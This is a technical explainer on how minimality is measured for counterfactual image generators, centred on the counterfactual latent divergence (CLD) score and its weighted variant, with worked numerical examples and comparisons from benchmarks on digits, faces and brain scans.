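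Encoders differ greatly in what they ignore. *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) tested whether people would match an image with another constructed so that a classifier represents the two almost identically. People matched them 98.7% of the time when the classifier was DenseNet121, but only 38.8% of the time when it was VGG16, which had the same kind of training. These were classifiers rather than VAEs, but any encoder could ignore differences that people notice.

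A second problem is that latent coordinates may be entangled, with each one responding to several features. Suppose that fully changing an image's digit moves it by 1 unit, and fully changing its slant also moves it by 1 unit, at right angles to the first change. A counterfactual that fully changes the digit and leaves the slant alone is at distance 1 from the original. A worse one that changes the digit by 0.6 and the slant by 0.8 is also at distance 1, since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. If one coordinate represents digit and the other represents slant, we can tell the two counterfactuals apart by comparing slant alone, which changes by 0 in the first and 0.8 in the second. If each coordinate mixes digit and slant, we cannot separate the wanted change from the unwanted one by dropping a coordinate.

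Equal steps in latent space can also produce very different changes in an image. A step among the 3s may slightly thicken the strokes, while a step of the same length near the boundary with the 8s may turn a 3 into an 8. The underlying difficulty, described in *Decoder ensembling for learned latent geometries* (2024), is that one can deform a latent space almost arbitrarily, adjust the decoder to match, and get a model that generates exactly the same distribution of images.

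For example, two images might have codes (1, 0) and (2, 0), which are 1 apart. A twist of the latent plane around its centre could leave points at radius 1 in place and turn points at radius 2 by 180 degrees. The second code would become (−2, 0), and the distance would become 3. The twist leaves a standard two-dimensional Gaussian unchanged, and a decoder that first undoes the twist produces the same images as before, so nothing in the images shows whether the distance should be 1 or 3.

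The Kullback-Leibler divergence partly avoids this problem. Doubling every latent coordinate doubles both the gaps and the spreads, so two distributions with means of 0 and 2 and spreads of 1 have a divergence of 2 both before and after. The twist also leaves the divergence unchanged if it transforms the whole distributions and not just their means. But a VAE's encoder can return only Gaussians with independent coordinates, and a twist would usually distort these into other shapes. The spreads also depend on training. A heavier weight on staying near the reference distribution tends to widen them, which makes divergences smaller.

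Retraining a model can change the distances in its latent space. In *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models*, Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025) trained a model repeatedly on gene-activity data. Each run produced similar clusters of cells, but the distances between clusters varied considerably. Melistas and colleagues, however, report that their minimality scores were similar when they replaced the VAE's divergence with LPIPS or with distances from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. They give no figures for this comparison. If the result holds more widely, model rankings may be less sensitive to the encoder than individual distances are.

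### Perceptual distances and human judgement

LPIPS replaces the VAE with a network trained to classify photographs. It passes both images through the network and compares their activations at several layers, from early ones that respond to edges and textures to later ones that respond to larger patterns. It then combines the differences using weights fitted to human judgements of image similarity.

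Those judgements come from a data set called BAPPS, which contains about 484,000 of them, according to *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026). In its main task, people see a small patch of an image and two distorted versions, and choose the version that looks more like the original. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), which introduced LPIPS, scores a measure by the share of people who agree with its choice. If four out of five people prefer one version, a measure that chooses it gets 80%. A randomly chosen person would score 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% on average, so a measure can score well below 100% and still match human performance.

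LPIPS can follow human judgement well on whether two images look alike overall. In the experiment with DenseNet121 and VGG16, it ranked all four networks that had the same kind of training in the same order as people did, although its scores were lower. However, the BAPPS distortions, such as blur and compression, differ from the changes that matter for a counterfactual.

More recent tests examine similarity in a particular respect. In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) showed people three generated images and asked which was the odd one out in an aspect such as colour, pose or lighting. The table shows how often each method chose the same image as a randomly chosen person, across 2,000 sets of three images and about 20,800 questions.

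| Method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3% |
| LPIPS | 46.2% |
| DreamSim | 50.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, told the aspect | 58.4% |
| Wang and colleagues' model, told the aspect | 64.7% |
| Another person | 67.5% |

LPIPS and DreamSim produce the same result whichever aspect is being compared, so they could not have done well on every question. Their low scores reflect the limits of a single overall similarity score more than poor visual perception. Evaluating a counterfactual requires separate scores for the aspects that should change and those that should stay the same.

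Wang and colleagues' model accepts the aspect to compare as text, so in principle it could compare images on slant alone. But it does not separate aspects completely. When the text specified only the number of objects, the model still rated a pair of ducks as more similar to another pair of ducks than to pairs of other things. On images from 17 outside programs, including image editors, its agreement with people was 10 points lower than people's agreement with each other.

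Two other studies support the view that the right measure depends on the task. *CLPIPS* (2026) concludes that existing similarity measures still do not match people's judgements for particular users or tasks, and retrains LPIPS on people's own rankings. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) compares pairs of crops from real textures with pairs of real and generated crops. DreamSim rated the two real crops as the closest more consistently than LPIPS did.

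A more accurate network does not necessarily give a better distance. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) describes earlier results in which the features of better classifiers sometimes matched human judgements less well. Neither Sanchez and Tsaftaris nor Melistas and colleagues tested the VAE's divergence against human judgements of similarity.

### Accounting for correlations

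Mahalanobis distance adjusts for how features vary together. For a difference d between two cases and a matrix Σ of the features' variances and covariances, the distance is √(dᵀ Σ⁻¹ d). If stroke thickness and brightness each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, raising both by 1 gives a distance of about 1.05, while raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 gives about 3.16.

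| Change | Euclidean | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness +1 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| Brightness +1, thickness +1 | 1.41 | 1.05 |
| Brightness +1, thickness −1 | 1.41 | 3.16 |

Mahalanobis distance is smaller for changes that follow the usual pattern in the data, which helps to detect unrealistic combinations such as very bright, thin strokes. But it can also work against minimality. In the digit model that Kladny and colleagues used, an intervention on brightness should not change thickness, yet an image with thicker strokes has a smaller Mahalanobis distance from the original than one where only brightness changes.

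Zhang and colleagues use a version of this distance on the internal features of the classifier being explained. They give extra weight to features whose distributions differ most between the original class and the target class. In their example, the 16th feature separates 9s from 4s much better than the 10th does. Their formula therefore penalises changes to the 16th feature more heavily, even though turning a 9 into a 4 requires changing features like it, so the extra weight discourages the wanted change rather than side effects. A classifier's features may also leave out slant and stroke width, since it can often recognise a digit without them.

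### Separating the wanted change

A disentangled encoder is designed to put the feature that should change in one part of the code and everything else in another. Zhao, Broelemann and Kasneci (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation via Search in Gaussian Mixture Distributed Latent Space*, train two encoders on handwritten digits. One learns a code that separates the classes. They train the other against a classifier that predicts the digit from its code, to make that prediction fail. A decoder rebuilds the image from both codes, so the second must contain the information the first leaves out. In the paper's examples, changing the first code and keeping the second preserves more of the original's tilt and stroke thickness than three other methods do.

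*Counterfactual Explanation for Regression via Disentanglement in Latent Space* (Zhao, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2023) uses a similar design for numerical targets and rotates digits by up to 45 degrees while keeping the writing style.

They designed these encoders to produce counterfactuals, but the same division could help measure them. Comparing only the second code would leave out the change of digit and measure the rest. This would work well only if the remaining features were independent of the digit. If 8s tend to have thicker strokes than 3s, stroke thickness helps predict the digit, so the second encoder has to discard some information about thickness to prevent that prediction. The comparison would then miss part of any unwanted change in thickness.

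### Distances along the data manifold

Another approach keeps the latent space but measures distances through the decoded images. The images that a decoder can generate form a curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible images. Decoding closely spaced points along a path between two codes and adding up the differences between neighbouring images gives the length of that path. The shortest path is called a geodesic, and its length is the distance between the codes. Twisting the latent plane does not change this distance, because the decoded images stay the same.

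Syrota and colleagues prove that these distances are the same for any two models that generate the same distribution, if different codes always produce different images and some technical conditions hold. They also show that straight-line distances can have this property only if the surface is flat.

To test the practical benefit, they trained 30 models from different random starting points and measured the distances between the same 100 pairs of test images in each. They did this for handwritten digits and for photographs of faces. On both, geodesic distances varied less from model to model than straight-line distances between codes, even though the face model did not guarantee that different codes would give different images. The experiment did not test whether the distances matched human judgement, and it did not include the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Geodesics are slower to compute,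 because each pair of images requires its own search for the shortest path.

Measuring along the surface corrects one fault of pixel distance, which can ignore how far a stroke moves. Moving the one-pixel-wide stroke by one pixel or by five changes 40 pixels, so the Euclidean distance is 6.3 either way. If a model can generate only images of single strokes, its path has to pass through the positions in between, and the distance for five pixels is about 5 × 6.3 = 31.6. But each step is still measured by pixel distance, so moving the stroke by one pixel remains a larger change than the 4.5 that pixel distance gives for erasing it. Syrota and colleagues acknowledge that the user still has to choose how to compare neighbouring images, and that this choice directly affects the final distances.

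## Counterfactual latent divergence, step by step

A single value of any latent distance doesn't show whether a counterfactual is minimal. Suppose the divergence between a handwritten 3 and the 8 generated from it is 17. That number depends partly on the encoder's spreads and partly on the two classes. Turning a 3 into an 8 only requires closing two gaps, but turning it into a 1 means removing most of the figure, so 17 might be too much change for the 8 and too little for the 1. A generator that returns the 3 unchanged would get the smallest possible distance, zero, without producing an 8.

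Sanchez and Tsaftaris therefore compare the divergence with the divergences between the same 3 and real images of other people's 3s and 8s. By their standard, a good counterfactual is farther from the original than most other 3s are, but closer than most real 8s are.

### Building the score

The calculation has four steps:

1. Compute div, the latent divergence between the counterfactual and the factual.
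2. Compute the divergence between the factual and every real image of the target class. These values form the set S_CF. The target share, P(S_CF ≤ div), is the proportion of them that are no larger than div.
3. Do the same for real images of the factual's own class, which gives the set S_F. The own-class share, P(S_F ≥ div), is the proportion of these values that are no smaller than div.
4. Combine the two shares:

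CLD = log(exp P(S_CF ≤ div) + exp P(S_F ≥ div)).

The logarithm is natural, and lower scores are better. A low target share means few real 8s are as close to the original as the generated one, which is the minimality requirement. A low own-class share means the image has moved farther than most other 3s, which is supposed to show that the intervention had an effect. The two requirements compete because, as div grows, the target share never falls and the own-class share never rises.

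The score depends only on the order of the divergences, so doubling each one or taking its square root would leave both shares unchanged. The units therefore don't matter, but an encoder that changes the order still changes the score.

Sanchez and Tsaftaris describe the combination in the last step, known as LogSumExp, as a smooth approximation to the maximum. They chose it because it penalises a high value in either share more than a plain sum would. For numbers between 0 and 1 the effect is mild. If the shares are p and q, the score is close to

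0.69 + (p + q)/2 + (p − q)²/8,

which is mostly the average of the two shares, with a small extra charge for imbalance. Shares of 0.5 and 0.5 give 1.19, while shares of 0 and 1 give 1.31. A plain sum would be 1 in both cases.

Anyone implementing the score should check which set goes in which term, because Komanduri and colleagues print S_CF in both in their survey. With S_CF in both, the two shares would add up to 1, apart from ties, and the score would be lowest when div equalled the median distance to the target class. The score would then favour an 8 that is as far from the original as a typical 8 written by someone else.

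### A worked example

Suppose there are ten other 3s and ten real 8s, with these divergences from the original 3:

- Other 3s: 5, 7, 8, 10, 12, 14, 16, 19, 23, 30
- Real 8s: 15, 18, 22, 25, 28, 31, 35, 38, 42, 50

If the counterfactual has a div of 17, one real 8 (the one at 15) is at least as close to the original, so the target share is 0.1. Three of the other 3s (those at 19, 23 and 30) are at least as far away, so the own-class share is 0.3. The score is log(e^0.1 + e^0.3) = log(1.105 + 1.350) = 0.90. The table gives the result for other values of div.

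| div | Target share | Own-class share | CLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.31 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.04 |
| 17 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.89 |
| 24 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| 40 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.17 |

At a div of 4, the counterfactual is closer to the original than any other 3, so the intervention looks too weak. At 40, it is farther from the original than most real 8s, so the intervention looks too strong. Any div between 19 and 22 gives the best score, 0.89.

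The score alone doesn't show the direction of the error. Counterfactuals at 17 and 24 both score 0.90, although one has moved less than the ideal and the other more. Reporting the two shares next to the score would show which is which. The score also doesn't show how extreme an error is. Every div below 5 or above 50 scores 1.31, so a div of 51 scores the same as a div of 500.

### The original experiment

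Sanchez and Tsaftaris used CLD to choose the guidance scale s for Diff-SCM on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They varied s from 0, where the model returns the original digit, to 3, where guidance largely overrides it, and found high scores at both ends. The average score was lowest at 0.7, so they used that value for all their MNIST experiments.

They also compared Diff-SCM with two earlier methods that look for counterfactuals to a classifier's decisions. Each method had to turn test digits into other, randomly chosen digits. The average CLD was 1.08 for Diff-SCM, 1.19 for a method by Schut and colleagues, and 1.25 for one by Van Looveren and Klaise.

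The comparison favours Diff-SCM in two ways. Sanchez and Tsaftaris tuned it on the same score they used to compare the methods, and they describe no such tuning for the other two. They also note that the earlier papers changed digits into similar ones, such as a 4 into a 1 or a 9, so random targets made the task harder than in those papers.

The setting with the best CLD also beat the other methods on IM1 and IM2, and its images looked best. Sanchez and Tsaftaris regard this as evidence that CLD suits the evaluation of counterfactuals. But IM1 and IM2 measure realism, by checking how well networks trained on particular digits can reconstruct the image, and the paper notes that neither takes minimality into account. CLD's agreement with these measures shows that a scale of 0.7 gives realistic digits, but it is weak evidence that CLD measures how much of the original survives.

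### What counts as a good score

The paper gives no limits for CLD, but they follow from the formula. The score is log 2 = 0.69 if both shares are 0 and log(2e) = 1.69 if both are 1. The upper limit is nearly unreachable, because every real 8 would have to be closer to the original 3 than any other 3 is. Normally, a larger proportion of the 3s than of the 8s lies within any given distance of the original. The shares then add up to at most 1, apart from ties, and the score can't exceed log(1 + e) = 1.31.

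Returning the original unchanged would also get that score, so the method that scored 1.25 did only slightly better than doing nothing.

The lower limit of 0.69 is not always reachable either, because it requires a div larger than the distance to every other 3 and smaller than the distance to every real 8. In the worked example, the two sets of distances overlap and the best possible score is 0.89. An unusual 3 that already resembles an 8 may have more overlap and a higher minimum, so the same score can be the best possible for one image and mediocre for another.

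A real 8 picked at random from the data set is another useful comparison, because it preserves nothing of the original on purpose. Its target share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, since the image is simply one of the 8s in the ranking. If the real 8s are all farther away than the other 3s, its own-class share is 0, and its average score over a large data set is

∫₀¹ log(1 + e^p) dp ≈ 0.98.

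Overlap between the classes raises this figure. In the worked example, the average over the ten real 8s is 1.07, though about 0.03 of the increase comes from the small number of images. If the distances to the 3s and the 8s followed the same distribution, the average would be 1.23.

Diff-SCM's score of 1.08 falls between 0.98 and 1.23. Whether it is better than the score for an 8 written by someone else depends on how much the digits overlap in that particular autoencoder's latent space. The published comparison has no row for random images, though adding one would have taken little extra computation because the calculation already includes distances to real images.

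In the same figures, a random 8 has a better (lower) average CLD than the unchanged original, even though it keeps nothing of the original writer's handwriting. This is reasonable, because the unchanged image is still a 3 and the goal was an 8. But it means that a high CLD may come from changing the image too little, and that a lower CLD does not always mean that more of the original survived.

### Changes the score does not register

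For a given factual and target class, CLD depends only on div. In the worked example, any 8 with a div of 20 scores 0.89, whether it keeps the original slant or has a new one. The score doesn't indicate which attributes account for the distance.

The score also doesn't measure whether the digit changed. One of the other 3s has a divergence of 23 from the original. If a generator returned that image when asked for an 8, it would score 0.94, because three real 8s are at least as close to the original and two of the 3s, including the returned image itself, are at least as far away. That is better than the real 8s' average of 1.07. Sanchez and Tsaftaris include the own-class share to make sure that the counterfactual is "far enough from the factual class", but the share measures distance from one particular 3, and other 3s can also be far from it.

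A harder problem is that the correct counterfactual may not have the best div. Suppose that digit and handwriting style occupy separate latent coordinates, that 3s and 8s come in the same range of styles, and that all the encoder's spreads are equal. The divergence is then the sum of a digit contribution and a style contribution. In the worked example, the other 3s have an average divergence of 14.4 from the original, all of it due to style. The real 8s average 30.4, of which style again contributes 14.4 and the digit contributes the other 16.

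A counterfactual that changed the digit and nothing else would therefore have a div of 16, which scores 0.95. Another generator might always draw the same 8 in an average style, whoever wrote the original. Squared differences between two random writers are, on average, twice as large as those between one writer and the average style. For a typical writer, this standard 8 would therefore add half of 14.4 to the distance, for a div of 23.2 and a score of 0.90. The standard 8 has a small advantage only because one real 3 lies at exactly 16. If that 3 were slightly closer, both would score 0.90. An 8 that has lost the original handwriting thus gets a CLD score at least as good as one that has kept all of it. Strong guidance tends to produce standard 8s of this kind.

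The correct counterfactual scores even worse when the intended change is small compared with the natural variation within a class. If the digit contributed 2 to the divergence instead of 16, the correct 8 would be closer to the original than any other 3 and would score 1.31, the same as leaving the original unchanged.

### The weighted version

Melistas and colleagues ran into this difficulty in their 2024 benchmark when they applied CLD to photographs of faces, with interventions that added or removed a smile or a pair of glasses. Two smiling strangers usually differ far more than one person does with and without a smile, so the edited photograph was nearly always closer to the original than other faces with the same label were. In an early version of the paper, they report average own-class shares from 0.78 to above 0.99, depending on the model. They acknowledge there that these shares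 could not separate effective changes from changes that were too small, because smiles and glasses are less distinctive than features such as gender or background.

Their response was to give each term a weight:

weighted CLD = log(w₁ · exp P(S_CF ≤ div) + w₂ · exp P(S_F ≥ div)).

They say the weights should depend on how much each variable affects the image. In the early version, w₁ is 0.8 and w₂ is 0.2 for both the faces and MorphoMNIST, a version of MNIST with controlled stroke thickness and brightness. Because these weights sum to 1, the score runs from 0 to 1, instead of from 0.69 to 1.69 as in the original version. The benchmark's published scores lie between 0.268 and 0.38, below the original version's minimum, so they can't be meaningfully compared with Diff-SCM's 1.08.

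Subtracting a constant would convert one scale into the other only if both weights were 0.5, which would lower every score by 0.69. Unequal weights also change which counterfactuals score best, as the worked example shows.

| div | Original CLD | Weighted CLD |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.31 | 0.30 |
| 14.5 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 17 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| 24 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| 40 | 1.17 | 0.68 |

The weighting penalizes large changes more and unchanged images much less. A div of 40 scores better than a div of 4 under the original score, but much worse under the weighted one. The best div falls from between 19 and 22 to between 14 and 15, just below that of the nearest real 8. Any div of 25 or more now scores worse than returning the original image, even though seven of the ten real 8s are at least that far away. If the classes did not overlap, a random real 8 would score about 0.42 on average, compared with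 0.295 for an unchanged image.

Attributes such as stroke thickness have no classes, so for MorphoMNIST, Melistas and colleagues divided each continuous attribute into ten bins and treated each bin as a class when computing the weighted score. This works best when an intervention moves the attribute well outside its original bin. If thickness changes only within a bin, the target class and the factual's own class contain the same images. The two shares then add up to 1, apart from ties, and with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 the score is lowest when the image does not change. If thickness just crosses a boundary, the target class contains different images, although the change may be no larger.

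The choice of autoencoder also affects div. Melistas and colleagues train one that does not receive the attributes as inputs, and *Causal-Adapter* follows the same procedure. An autoencoder that did receive them could leave them out of its latent code, because its decoder would already have the information. Changing the digit might then hardly affect div.

Giving the own-class share less weight reduces the penalty for small edits, but it doesn't help distinguish a successful small edit from no edit. In the benchmark, the hierarchical VAE at first reconstructed the original faces regardless of the intervention. Melistas and colleagues then trained it further until it applied the interventions. Afterwards, classifiers detected the requested smiles with an F1 score of 0.998 and the requested glasses with 0.981, where 1 is perfect. The model's weighted CLD was 0.295 both before and after the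 extra training.

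## What the scores show and what other tests add

CLD does not show whether an intervention worked, so researchers report it alongside other tests. Three of these come from the formal theory of counterfactuals.

### Composition, effectiveness and reversibility

In 1998, Galles and Pearl proved that three properties hold in every causal model:

- Composition: setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else.
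- Effectiveness: a variable that an intervention sets to a value takes that value.
- Reversibility: if setting A to a makes B equal b, and setting B to b makes A equal a, then A and B take the values a and b.

Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, turned these properties into tests that need no true counterfactual. Let G(x, a, b) be the image that a generator returns for the original x when its attributes change from a to b. The three errors are

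composition error = d(x, G(x, a, a))

reversibility error = d(x, G(G(x, a, b), b, a))

effectiveness error = d(b, P(G(x, a, b))).

Here P predicts the attributes from an image, and d is a suitable distance, such as the sum of absolute pixel changes for images. The first test applies an intervention that should change nothing, and the second makes a change and then undoes it. Repeating either test several times exposes damage that is hard to see after one round.

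In a causal model without feedback loops, reversibility follows from composition, as *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) points out. A trained generator only approximates such a model, so it can do well on one of these tests and worse on the other. *Causal-Adapter* includes two versions of its method, built on different image generators. When the researchers requested no change to high-resolution faces, the average pixel error was 0.010 for the older version and 0.001 for the newer one. When they changed whether a person wore glasses and then changed it back, the older version did better, with an error of 0.049 compared with 0.086. A likely reason is that the newer version edits an image using the difference between its old and new attributes, so it alters very little when no change is requested.

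Reversibility also assumes that the counterfactual image contains enough information to recover the original. Adding a hat can hide a person's hair, so even a perfect edit might be impossible to undo from the image alone. Melistas and colleagues left this test out of their benchmark because interventions cannot always be undone. Xia and colleagues kept it but dropped composition, which they consider ill-defined for guided sampling. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) suggests a stricter form of composition, which compares interventions made one after another with the same interventions made together. For example, adding a smile and then glasses should give the same face as adding both at once.

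An effectiveness score is only as reliable as the predictor used to measure it. Monteiro and colleagues warn that a predictor trained on correlated attributes may learn a shortcut, such as judging age by baldness. They reduce this risk by resampling the training data to make the attributes independent. Some attributes are also hard to classify. In the 2024 benchmark, the baldness classifier reached an F1 score of only 0.721 on real photographs, so a low effectiveness score for baldness may be partly due to classifier errors.

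### Realism and off-target change

The usual measure of realism is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A network trained to classify photographs turns each image into a list of features, and FID compares the features of the generated images with those of real ones. For a single feature, FID is the squared difference between the two means plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations. If the real images have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the generated ones a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, the FID is 1 + 1 = 2. The full version also accounts for correlations between features.

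FID compares whole sets of images, so it would stay the same if the counterfactuals were shuffled and each person received someone else's. A generator can also score well on FID by changing very little. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) notes that counterfactuals share most of their pixels with the originals, which makes FID too low. It therefore also reports a split version, which divides the originals and the counterfactuals into two halves each, compares each half of the originals with the opposite half of the counterfactuals, and averages the results over ten such splits.

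Researchers detect off-target change by using attribute predictors to check the features that the intervention should have left alone. This works only for labeled features. The table shows how four faulty generators would perform on these tests if used to turn 3s into 8s. The second generator returns the original when no change is requested.

| What the generator does | Composition | Reversibility | Effectiveness | FID | Slant predictor |
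|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns the original | Passes | Passes | **Fails** | Passes | Passes |
| Draws the new digit in someone else's handwriting | Passes | **Fails** | Passes | Passes | **Fails** |
| Blurs every image slightly | **Fails** | **Fails** | Passes | **Fails** | Passes |
| Reverses the slant whenever it changes the digit | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | **Fails** |

The first fault is common. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* explains that a model trained only to reconstruct its input can ignore the requested attribute and return the input unchanged.

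The last generator passes the FID test if left and right slants are equally common. It is an image version of the rival model from the start, in which y = 2x + u became y = 2x − u after the intervention. That rival is a consistent causal model, so it satisfies all three properties exactly, and no test derived from them can reject it. Detecting the reversed slant requires a slant predictor or a measure of distance from the original, and a minimality score is meant to detect changes like this that the other tests miss.

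### The 2024 benchmark

Melistas and colleagues compared VAEs, hierarchical VAEs and GANs on three data sets, using four causal graphs that they specified in advance:

- MorphoMNIST: stroke thickness affects brightness, and both affect the image, as does the digit.
- CelebA, simple graph: smiling and glasses affect the image and are assumed to be unrelated.
- CelebA, complex graph: age and gender affect beard and baldness.
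- ADNI, a collection of brain scans from an Alzheimer's study: the image depends directly on brain volume, ventricle volume and which slice of the brain it shows. The graph also includes age, sex and a gene called ApoE.

The table gives the weighted version of CLD, with the best score in each column in bold.

| Model | MorphoMNIST | CelebA, simple | CelebA, complex | ADNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | **0.268** | 0.301 | **0.299** | 0.352 |
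| Hierarchical VAE | 0.272 | **0.295** | 0.305 | **0.347** |
| GAN | 0.286 | 0.380 | 0.304 | 0.353 |

Only the GAN's score, 0.380, is far from the others. This fits the researchers' observation that the GAN altered faces and backgrounds. The remaining scores differ only slightly, and some of those differences conflict with the other tests.

On MorphoMNIST, the plain VAE has the best CLD and the hierarchical VAE the second best. But when the intervention was on the digit, a classifier found the requested digit in only 77.5% of the plain VAE's images, compared with 97.2% of the hierarchical VAE's. The hierarchical VAE also kept the other attributes closer to their correct values, with an average error of 0.117 for thickness and 2.10 for brightness, compared with 0.139 and 4.64 for the plain VAE. When the intervention was on brightness, however, the digit remained recognisable in 93.5% of the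 hierarchical VAE's images, compared with 98.8% of the plain VAE's.

A diffusion model that the researchers tried separately shows the same conflict. On MorphoMNIST, its reconstruction error without any intervention was 17.98, nearly five times the GAN's 3.81, but its CLD was slightly better, at 0.282. On CelebA with the simple graph, its CLD of 0.299 was better than the VAE's, but its LPIPS distance from the original rose from 0.081 after one round of reconstruction to 0.542 after ten, when it was the worst of the four models.

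### Causal-Adapter on the same tests

*Causal-Adapter* follows the benchmark's protocol for CelebA's complex graph and for ADNI. It also tests a version that restricts edits to the relevant parts of the image. For each word of its prompt, the generator computes a map that sets how strongly the word affects each region. The restricted version changes only the maps for the attributes being edited.

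The next table gives the results for faces. The first four columns give each attribute's F1 score when the intervention was on that attribute. Reconstruction is the LPIPS distance in the composition test.

| Model | Age | Gender | Beard | Baldness | Reconstruction | FID | CLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 35.0 | 90.9 | 29.6 | 41.2 | 0.282 | 59.4 | **0.299** |
| Hierarchical VAE | **65.4** | 94.9 | 44.1 | **61.1** | 0.122 | 35.7 | 0.305 |
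| GAN | 41.3 | 98.2 | 23.3 | 49.2 | 0.276 | 27.9 | 0.304 |
| Causal-Adapter | 58.5 | **99.9** | **52.1** | 58.8 | **0.017** | 8.2 | 0.310 |
| Causal-Adapter, restricted | 57.1 | 99.7 | 48.2 | 51.4 | – | **5.2** | 0.301 |

The unrestricted method has the worst CLD, although it reconstructs faces far more accurately than the older models and produces far more realistic ones. The reconstruction score measures accuracy when no change is requested, so a generator can score well on it and still alter too much when editing a face. After an intervention on gender, the average LPIPS distance from the original was 0.157, about nine times the reconstruction distance. The 0.157 includes both the requested change and any side effects.

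The VAE has the best CLD, although it often failed to make the requested change. The score's weights may explain this. If the published scores use the weights from the benchmark's early version, returning every face unchanged would score about 0.295, which would beat every model in the table and tie with the hierarchical VAE's winning score on the simple graph. Causal-Adapter's CLD of 0.310 instead of 0.299 could therefore mean that it changed too much, or that it made more of the requested changes.

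Restricting the edits lowered CLD from 0.310 to 0.301 and cut the LPIPS distance from the original by 30% to 59%, depending on the attribute. But it also made the interventions less effective, especially for baldness. When baldness changed, the F1 score for age, which should have stayed the same, fell from 89.4 to 81.5.

The brain scans show this problem more clearly. The table gives the average error in ventricle volume after an intervention on the ventricles and after an intervention on which slice the image shows. Choosing another slice cannot change the patient's ventricles, so the second error measures off-target change.

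| Model | Ventricle error, ventricles changed | Ventricle error, slice changed | FID | CLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.20 | 0.08 | 278.2 | 0.352 |
| Hierarchical VAE | 0.04 | 0.06 | 74.7 | 0.347 |
| GAN | 0.22 | 0.12 | 113.7 | 0.353 |
| Causal-Adapter | **0.03** | **0.03** | 9.1 | 0.346 |
| Causal-Adapter, restricted | 0.04 | 0.10 | **9.1** | **0.332** |

The restricted version clearly has the best CLD, but its off-target error is more than three times the unrestricted version's. Either the edit altered the ventricles or it made the predictor's estimates of them inaccurate. Both make the result worse but improve its CLD. The GAN almost never produced the requested slice, with an F1 score of 0.05, yet its CLD is within 0.007 of the unrestricted Causal-Adapter's.

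### How much the small differences mean

Melistas and colleagues give standard deviations for composition and effectiveness but not for CLD. *Causal-Adapter* reports CLD on faces as an average over three random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.001 for both versions of the method. The gap of 0.009 between the two versions is much larger than the variation between seeds. The older models' scores come from single runs, so we can't tell whether the gap between 0.310 and 0.299 is also larger than the variation between seeds.

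Scores vary with the choice of test images as well as with the seed. *Causal-Adapter* compares two variants of its method on CelebA's validation images and reports CLD scores of 0.317 and 0.310. On a sample of 400 of these images, the same variants score 0.320 and 0.312. Their order stays the same, but the scores change by as much as some of the gaps between models. The VAE used to measure the distances is a third source of variation, because research groups may each train their own.

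The 2,240 brain-scan test images come from only 38 people. If people's average scores had a standard deviation of 0.03, the standard error for 38 people would be 0.03/√38, or about 0.005, which is most of the range from 0.346 to 0.353. Because every model edits the same people's scans, comparing scores person by person could be more precise, but neither paper reports CLD that way.

The type of intervention can affect a minimality score more than the choice of model does. *Evaluation of 3D Counterfactual Brain MRI Generation* (2025) reports minimality scores for six models that changed the volumes of different brain regions. For each model, the scores ranged from about 0.3 for some regions to about 0.77 for others. Within a region, the six models differed by only 0.01 to 0.08. The ranking of the models also varied by region, and one model had the best score for four of the six regions but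 the second-worst for the ventricles. An average score across interventions can therefore depend heavily on which ones the researchers chose.

The evidence supports using CLD to spot large failures, such as the GAN's score of 0.380, but not to rank models whose scores differ by about 0.01, particularly when their interventions succeed at different rates.

### Distances and descriptions

Newer studies also report direct measures of closeness. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* uses LPIPS and the similarity between the two images as encoded by a network called SimSiam. As with pixel distance, a failed edit can score well on these measures. *Causal-Adapter* compares its method with commercial and open image editors on some of the CelebA faces. When asked to change a person's gender, Flux.1-Kontext-Dev had the smallest LPIPS distance, 0.048, but succeeded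 only 46% of the time. Causal-Adapter succeeded every time, with a distance of 0.053.

Spyrou, Vlontzos and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Steered Diffusion for Automated Video Counterfactual Generation*, try to leave the requested change out of the comparison. Their measure has three steps:

1. GPT-4 describes a frame of the original video and a frame of the edited one in detail, leaving out the attributes in the causal graph.
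2. A language model turns each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

If the edit adds a beard, neither description should mention beards, but a new background should appear in the second description and lower the score. Leaving out every attribute in the graph also avoids penalising legitimate downstream changes, such as hair loss after an intervention on age.

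The researchers tested this on 67 videos of faces, with interventions on age, gender, beard and baldness. They ran three video editors, first with an initial prompt and then with one that GPT-4 had refined after seeing the result. To measure effectiveness, they had a different model, LLaVA-NeXT, answer multiple-choice questions about the edited frames.

| Editor and prompt | Age correct | Beard correct | LPIPS (lower is better) | Description similarity (higher is better) |
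|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLATTEN, initial | 59.7% | 31.3% | 0.161 | 0.791 |
| FLATTEN, refined | 73.1% | 58.2% | 0.179 | 0.781 |
| Tune-A-Video, initial | 52.9% | 41.2% | 0.320 | 0.742 |
| Tune-A-Video, refined | 82.4% | 67.6% | 0.370 | 0.717 |
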